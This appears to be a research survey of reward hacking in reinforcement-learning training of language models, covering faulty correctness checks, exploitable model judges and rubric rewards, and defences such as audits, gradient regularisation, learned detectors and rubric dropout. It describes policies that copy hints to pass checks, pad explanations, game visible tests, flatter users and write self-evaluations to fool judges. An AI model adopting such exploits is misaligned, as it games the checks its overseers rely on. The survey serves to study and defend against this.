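The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct answer, a false pass (a wrong answer that the check accepts) and a rejected answer. If the model has a separate parameter for each response, training raises the probability of the false pass relative to the correct answer exactly when the false pass is already more likely. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also favour false passes, for instance because they use the same format as correct answers.

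The paper then proves that no method can reliably detect from the training record alone whether the check accepts wrong answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same check. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The prompts, sampled outputs, rewards and weight updates are identical in both, so a monitor that uses only these must give the same result. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce false passes without also reducing correct answers.

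This limit applies to KL penalties, which use only the policy and the check. A learned score can avoid it because a judge or reward model adds information from its own training. The score helps only to the extent that it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones that pass the check.

The proof leaves out false failures by assumption, and it rules out guarantees rather than success on a particular task.

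In an experiment with Qwen2-0.5B, training against a faulty check made correct answers rare within 20 rounds of GRPO. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the check looked only at the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest were wrong, so copying the hint produced a false pass. Before GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Over the 20 rounds, the share of answers on test prompts that the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The simple model predicts that false passes will spread when copying is more common than solving the task, as it was when GRPO began (39.1% of answers against 30.5%).

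The paper's remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are really correct. Training then subtracts an estimate of the update direction that makes false passes more likely. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were audited, about 72 labels per run.

A projection step, meant to keep the correction from lowering the acceptance rate, made correctness rise sooner but did not improve the final result. Plain subtraction reached 98.4% and 96.1%.

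The task had one obvious exploit, which the researchers had taught the model, and the audits were exact and free. Auditing a pension report might take a fact-checker an hour, and fact-checkers make mistakes too. But the experiment suggests that auditing a small random sample can help a developer a lot, as long as every accepted output has a chance of being in it.

### Checks on the reasons for a decision

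Open-ended answers usually have to give reasons, and researchers rarely have an answer key for those reasons. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting with an answer key. They used authorization policies, which are programs that allow or block an action, such as an agent's tool call, based on ten features of the situation. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can list every minimal set of features that determines each decision.

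A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. The exact reward measured how well the cited features matched the real reasons, counting both omissions and irrelevant additions. The researchers trained the model on flawed versions of this reward but also recorded its exact score. The table gives the exact score after 150 steps on policies held out from training. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where a row has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

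| Reward used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Credits any set of features sufficient for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Credits the real reasons cited, ignores additions | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a copy of the policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
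| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The second and third rewards did not penalise padding, and the model learned to pad. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run with the sufficiency reward, the reward on held-out cases was 0.940, while the exact score was 0.667. A judge would have the same weakness if it credited a pension report for every relevant factor mentioned and never penalised irrelevant ones.

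The reward that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all rewards were equal and gave no training signal. A gate based on that check would have passed nearly every explanation, leaving the learned score to rank them.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before training. They measured how often each flawed reward scored the worse of two prepared explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. For the same rate of ranking errors, rewards that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. This is a reason for developers to worry more about false passes than false failures when reducing one increases the other.

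The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency reward was 0.218 in the original set-up but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with other software, models and settings. The reward did some damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was larger than two standard errors. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the weights and the size of the trained adapter, but none accounted for it.

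The result for the language-model judge comes from a single run. The judge only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program scored them. This is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound, so the run provides little evidence about judges of whole reports.

### When the check is a judge

Many developers use a judge as the check because rules reject too many correct answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested such a check on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response, and graded correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers measured true quality by comparing the policy's answers to test questions with the answer key.

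When a smaller Qwen model was trained against this judge, its test accuracy peaked early while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. So the policy exploited the judge even though the judge was given the correct answer. The table shows final test accuracy with the judge and with a rule-based check.

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
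| No safeguard | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a safeguard, the larger policy ended up far worse than it started. These runs used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so removing that division is not enough to protect a weak judge.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the policy gradient. They reason that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change in the output greatly changes the judge's score, and that the penalty steers training toward flatter regions. In the unprotected run, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning.

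*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also discusses gradient regularisation and shows that it can suppress correct answers as easily as false passes, depending on which accepted answers are correct. This is compatible with the GSM8K result. The method worked there because the judge's errors apparently did form narrow peaks, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour exploits in flat regions. Even with regularisation, training with the judge left the two policies 15 and 8 percentage points behind training with the rule-based check.

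Knowing that a judge has flaws does not tell a developer which one a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose estimating this before training with a simple product. For each known type of empty answer, they measure how often the starting policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. They call the product the exposure, and multiplying it by the number of outputs per step gives the expected number of false passes:

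$$\text{false passes per step} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

Their runs sampled 256 outputs per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of outputs and that the judge accepts 90% of the time yields about 1.2 false passes per step. A flaw that appears in 4% of outputs yields about 6, even if the judge accepts it only 60% of the time.

In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on maths problems with a judge as the only reward, in 36 main runs covering seven judges. A hidden rule-based checker measured true correctness. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines the judge's acceptance rate with the policy's own habits. The acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in 2. A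 judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. Correct answers were rare there, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

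The untrained policy produced these answers in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce them. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. On GSM8K, however, the policies learned to fool the judge without it. An audit of known flaws would miss any exploit that the developer had not listed. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, since in several runs the policy later switched to one that the judge accepted more often.

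### Adding a learned score to a check that is too narrow

Some checks are accurate but measure too little. A program can test whether an answer contains exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek-V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. A panel of judges gave the model's answer to a request 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote little more than the numbers, passed the check and scored 2.00 for quality.

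Training on such checks makes this worse. Across five model configurations, training with only the check raised the share of prompts with all constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where a model newly passed the check, the quality rating fell by an average of 2.05 points. Every passing answer met the check's criteria, but the policy exploited how narrow those criteria were.

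An obvious repair is to add a learned score for quality. Pyatkin and colleagues did this in 2025 in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using a reward model trained on preferences. Yoon and colleagues tested a rule based on that approach, with a judge in place of the reward model:

$$R = v + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\,v > 0 \text{ and } s > \tau\,]$$

Here *v* is the share of constraints met, *s* the judge's score, τ the judge's average score on the training data and α a fixed bonus. The bonus is gated, but the gate opens if the answer meets just one of up to five constraints.

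Their own method, CALIF, replaces the judge with a likelihood. The reasoning starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of a response *y*, given a request *x* and constraints *c*, is proportional to the product of two terms:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The check stands in for the first term, and nothing in the reward stands in for the second, which is how natural the response would be as an answer to the request alone. CALIF estimates this as ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the response when it sees only the request. It compares ℓ with two reference values, ℓ₀ for the starting model's own answer to the request with constraints and ℓ₁ for its answer without them:

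$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The upper limit exists because a policy can hack likelihood too. When the reward simply rose with likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B wrote long, repetitive text, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

With CALIF, the five configurations met all constraints on an average of 34.6% of prompts, and quality stayed at 4.59. CALIF preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. A stronger KL penalty did worse. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% before training to 23.0%.

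The bonus kept quality near its starting level for every α from 1 down to even 0.001. This is expected in groups where every answer meets the same constraints, because GRPO cancels the weight there. With α = 0.1 and at most five constraints, the bonus is always worth less than meeting one more constraint, so it mainly separates answers that meet the same number. The cut-off at ℓ₁ can't explain the stable quality, since quality fell to 2.16 when the researchers kept that cut-off and removed the lower limit.

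Models trained with CALIF met the constraints more often than those trained with the judge bonus, but their responses scored lower on quality. Tülu 3 8B met the constraints on 29.8% of prompts with a quality score of 5.23 using CALIF, compared with 26.9% and 5.43 using a 30-billion-parameter judge. For Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, the figures were 43.3% and 4.95 with CALIF and 41.0% and 5.32 with the judge. The judge used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation, which may have helped it on quality. CALIF did better on most of the other measures and needs no extra model. But it assumes that the starting model already answers the request well, and likelihood under a small model would be a poor guide to whether a pension report is insightful.

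### A learned detector as the gate

If developers can't write a reliable check, they can train a model to recognise exploits and use its output as the gate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this in two stages. In the first, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to distinguish its outputs from genuine ones. The Auditor works from the reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker loses reward when it is caught. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

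$$R = s \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where *s* is the reward model's score, *A* the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the output is genuine, and γ a setting for how strict the gate is, usually 2 or 3. The reward contains no correctness check, so the component at risk is the learned score.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the Auditor, the rate ended at 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same as under ordinary training. In a coding task where the model could game visible tests, ordinary training raised the gaming rate from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the Auditor, the gaming rate was 18.4%, and slightly more programs passed hidden tests. GPT-4 classified which programs were gaming the tests, so the gaming rates depend on another model's judgment.

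With a learned gate, the policy could exploit the detector instead of the reward model. Beigi and colleagues argue that the detector doesn't have to be perfect, because it only has to ensure that genuine outputs receive more reward than exploits. Among outputs with high raw scores, genuine ones averaged 0.91 before gating and exploits averaged 0.89. After gating, genuine outputs kept 78.8–81.8% of their reward, depending on the task, and exploits kept 5.4–7.3%. An average exploit would need a raw score 11 to 15 times as high as a genuine output's to receive the same reward.

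Some evidence suggests that the gate does more than patch the reward model. Using the Hacker's outputs to retrain the reward model instead gave a gaming rate of 32.3%, compared with 18.4% with the gate.

But the shares kept are averages over a fixed collection of exploits, and the exploits a policy produces can change during training. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of outputs of either kind. Exploits that it misses would keep most of their reward, so training would reinforce them. Detection also transferred poorly to unfamiliar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on padding were only slightly better than chance at recognising gamed tests.

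A wider difference in reward also helps only if the policy produces some genuine outputs to compare with the exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained with PPO, which doesn't normalise rewards within groups. Ordinary GRPO does, so if all eight outputs in a group were exploits and each kept 6% of its reward, the normalisation would cancel the reduction.

The reply is therefore convincing for exploits similar to those the detector was trained on, in tasks that the policy can sometimes complete without an exploit. The objection still holds for new exploits, unless the detector keeps learning, as VARL's discriminator did. The Auditor stays frozen during the second stage, so a new exploit that gets past it would keep earning reward until the developers noticed.

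## Experiments on rubric rewards scored by models

No program can check most medical advice, so developers who train models to give it often have a judge model grade each answer against a rubric and use that grade as the entire reward. Experiments on such rewards also matter for tasks that have a correctness check, because once an answer passes a correctness gate, training pushes its rubric score up just as it would without the gate.

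### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that many later studies build on. They took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers and had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. A judge had to be able to assess each criterion by itself, without outside knowledge. The model also labelled each criterion, and the researchers set a weight for each label: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

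*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes-or-no criteria like these "atomic" and criteria that a judge scores on a scale "analytic".

Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. Explicit aggregation is the usual weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer an overall grade from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. This method needs no numerical weights, but nobody can see how the judge balanced the criteria.

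Under the weights in the explicit version, an answer that misses an essential criterion can score as high as one that meets them all. Suppose the rubric for the pension question has two essential criteria (the year of each reform and a link supporting it), one important criterion (other explanations for rising employment), one optional criterion (a summary) and one pitfall (no invented figures). The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that leaves out the years but meets the other four criteria scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. An answer that gives the years and links and invents no figures, but leaves out the summary and the other explanations, also scores 0.74.

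Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 grade given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. They found the weighted sum easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using criteria written for each prompt.

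A second experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It used some HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the judge's grade was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
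| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. According to the text, even the weakest rubric method significantly beat comparison with a reference answer, but its lead in the table is only 0.3 points.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned to fool this judge would appear to have improved. The GPQA result is less vulnerable to this problem because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

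### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, later measured how far a policy can exploit GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on either medical or science prompts and with either GPT-4o-mini or the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The reward was the weighted fraction of criteria met.

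To measure true quality, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were never used in the reward. Because only the grader changes, any difference between the two scores comes from how the judges apply the rubric.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and asked how many the panel rejected. For criterion *k* at checkpoint *t*, let *N<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if the judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let *J<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Summing over 300 test prompts,

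$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

The second and third columns below show how the judges compared with a majority vote of the panel before training. "False credits" are criteria that the judge marked as met but the panel did not, as a share of all criteria.

| Domain and judge | Agreement with panel | False credits | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
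| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. In medical runs, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points with both the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter policies, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

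The rate can also rise without an increase in false credits. If a policy gains 100 new credits and 39 are false, the rate is 39%. If it later gains only 60 and 39 are false, the rate is 65%, because genuine improvement has slowed. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produced more false credits over time, so the rise probably came from both more false credits and slower genuine improvement.

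The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret, because some of the remaining "exploitation" could be the panel's own mistakes. When medical and science experts graded some older models' answers, the panel members' agreement with them ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about the same, at 80.1 and 80.2, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The expert labels therefore don't show that the panel grades better than the strong judge.

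The strong judge also produced better results than the weak one on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded responses using the physicians' rubrics. The score of the policy trained on the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% over the second half of training, still above where it started. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

### How judges misapply a rubric

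Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as a pension report that gave the year of a reform but not the required link. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. For example, it might treat a passing mention of economic growth as another explanation for rising employment. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but different, such as a change in the early-retirement age when the criterion was about the normal pension age.

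The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. This would be useful to a developer writing criteria, since splitting a compound criterion into parts removes one common source of error. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

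The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference in log-probability per token:

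$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The gap is negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Across the four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The weak judge's reward was still at or near its highest point at the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

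This makes the gap an easy-to-compute signal for early stopping, at least in these runs, each of which used a single random seed. But the target is whatever the policy writes when it can see the rubric, so if the rubric is flawed, the gap will keep closing as the policy learns the flaw.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained policy with the medical policy trained on the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when comparing the answers without it. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

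| Quality, judged without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The study didn't train on rubrics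 with a different balance, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

The result also depends on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges to penalise padding and to prefer a short accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes, which puts the trained policy at a disadvantage. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained answers were shorter, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

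*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal in medicine with other models. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in only 1.2% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Both judges preferred the trained policy for dialogue and writing. The harm in medicine is therefore fairly well supported by model judges, though no people compared the answers. The science result is better evidence of how the judges differ than of how training changed the policy.

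### Which of these failures a correctness gate could address

A judge that misapplies a rubric needs a different fix from a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues did not include a separate correctness check in their reward, so we can only infer what effect a correctness gate would have had.

A gate would only partly limit the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a pension report names the wrong countries, the gate cancels any credit the judge gave by mistake, but that credit still counts when the countries are right. Correcting these mistakes requires a better judge or a program that checks the criterion in the judge's place.

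A gate can make up for an omission in the rubric if a program can test what was left out, and factual correctness is the obvious candidate. But in the medical run, conciseness fell more than three times as far as correctness, and a correctness gate would still pass a badly padded answer if it were entirely correct.

A gate that required every claim to be right might still limit length indirectly, because each extra claim would add a chance of failing. If each claim is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 67% of the time and one with 60 claims only 30% of the time. A gate that tested only the list of countries would not have this effect. Few open-ended tasks have a check that covers every claim, so most of the proposed defences try to improve the rubric score itself.

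### Writing criteria from the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric should concentrate on telling excellent answers from merely good ones. Their argument starts from the result that training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*s*/β), up to a constant. Suppose true quality and scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the untrained policy, and write *q*(*u*) for the true quality of an answer that scores *u*. The average true quality after training, which here equals the win rate against the untrained policy, is

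$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The exponential concentrates the trained policy's probability on high-scoring answers. With β = 0.1, answers in the top tenth of scores receive 63% of the probability, and those in the bottom half receive less than 1%. Mistakes among the highest scores can therefore ruin the result, even though mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter.

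The derivation assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score, even if one is padded. The theory therefore leaves out a common form of reward hacking.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt. It then compared two answers that the rubric scored highly and added or refined criteria to separate them. The researchers varied the quality and number of these pairs, using answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as "good" and from Gemini 2.5 Pro as "great". They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric as the reward and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often each rubric picked the better of two strong answers.

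| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

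The researchers counted ties as errors, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the refined rubrics declined much later, so refinement delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

The comparison of one good pair with one great pair is clean and supports the theory. The last two rows fit less well, since the diverse pairs gave better policies but slightly lower accuracy on strong answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that the rubric writer and the judge would have the same preferences, but it means that the win rates can't measure anything GPT-4.1 overlooks. The gain is smaller on HealthBench, which is a more independent test. All the rubrics used a weighted average, which Zhang and colleagues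 call suboptimal, leaving alternatives for later work.

### Letting programs settle some criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* addresses the judge's mistakes with RLR³, a method for training on questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares that value with the target to decide whether the criterion is met. The language model isn't shown the target or the image, so it can't copy the target by mistake or work out the answer itself. A judge marks the remaining criteria.

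To test this, the researchers built 1,000 faulty answers, some of them written to deceive. One answer, to a question about which of six books was cheapest, surrounded the prices with contour integrals and eigenvalues and never named a book. An ordinary judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no answer to copy, so the program gave it zero. The program lowered the rate of false credits from 21.2% to 18.0% across all the deceptive answers, and from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never reached a conclusion. Accuracy on normal answers hardly changed. These improvements are modest and were measured on a fixed set of tricks, and a policy in training could still learn others.

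Training Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with the full method raised its average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5% to between 77.7% and 78.2%, depending on the training data. Training with only final-answer checks raised it to between 76.4% and 77.4%. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks.

The study included no training run without the method's gate on essential criteria, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the gate. The gate may even do harm in some groups, because the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group before applying it. If an answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria where the best answer scores 1, stretching lowers both scores to 0.5. Both criteria then count as only partly met, so the gate gives this nearly perfect answer no reward.

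### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reason that a policy finds shortcuts because the rubric rewards the same things at every step. For instance, if many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, the policy can learn to open every reply with a bulleted list. Their method randomly removes a fraction *f* of the criteria from each rubric at each training step, keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all the answers in a group, so their scores stay comparable.

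Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout doesn't change which answers training favours on average. It only adds noise. With δ<sub>k</sub> for the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion *k* and the group's average verdict, the variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers lead their group by the same total, one from a single criterion worth 1 and the other from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With half the criteria dropped, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that noisier signals slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not a demonstrated mechanism.

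They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the models on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, and measured true quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | Steps 400–600 |
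|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline afterwards. On ResearchQA, scores still fell by 16 to 18 points, compared with 21.5 for the full rubric. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more than dropout, if a developer could run the stronger judge often enough to find it. Most comparisons used only one run per setting. In medicine, the smallest model gained nothing from dropping half the criteria.

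If several criteria ask for nearly the same thing, dropping one leaves the others to reward the same shortcut. When half the criteria are dropped at random, three near-duplicates all disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most did worse than using the full rubric, ending at 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard.

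Dropout can make false credits harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs rubrics before training starts, makes a similar point about defences that act only during training. Yang and colleagues also had both judges grade with the benchmarks' own rubrics, so the scores would miss any fault those rubrics don't cover.

### Vetoes against known tricks

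Some developers add criteria that describe a trick, and veto the reward if a response uses it. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* reported that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and proposed criteria against this. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, August 2025) is another source for the idea, and *CARE* cites it as evidence that vetoes work.

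*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared Rubicon-Preview, which was trained with rubric anchors, with the Qwen3-30B-A3B model it started from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, but worse on IFEval and IFBench. A language model judges Arena-Hard, while programs check most of the instructions in the other two. The difference in results could mean that training partly taught the model to please judges, or that the training data neglected precise instructions. The comparison covers the entire training recipe, so it can't show whether the vetoes helped. The researchers who ran it were also promoting a competing method.

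A veto can cause problems of its own if avoiding a trick earns reward, because a policy may then aim for that reward instead of a good answer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a one-sided version for image generation. With *z* for the preference reward and *d* = 1 if a detector finds a known exploit,

$$z' = z - d\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with an exploit loses any positive reward, and an image without one gains nothing extra. But if an image with an exploit scores 1.2 and a clumsy one without an exploit scores −0.4, the first drops only to 0 and still ranks higher. As with Countdown-Code, a policy that can't yet do the task well may learn the exploit anyway. CARE avoids this problem because its product gives violations a zero, the lowest possible score.

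### Essential criteria against plain weighting

The reports on these defences don't isolate the effect of making some criteria essential. Both Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used weighted averages throughout, the RLR³ experiments always kept the gate, and the test of Rubicon-Preview compared whole models. The closest evidence comes from *AdvancedIF*, which made every criterion essential, and from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which tested groups of criteria that must all hold.

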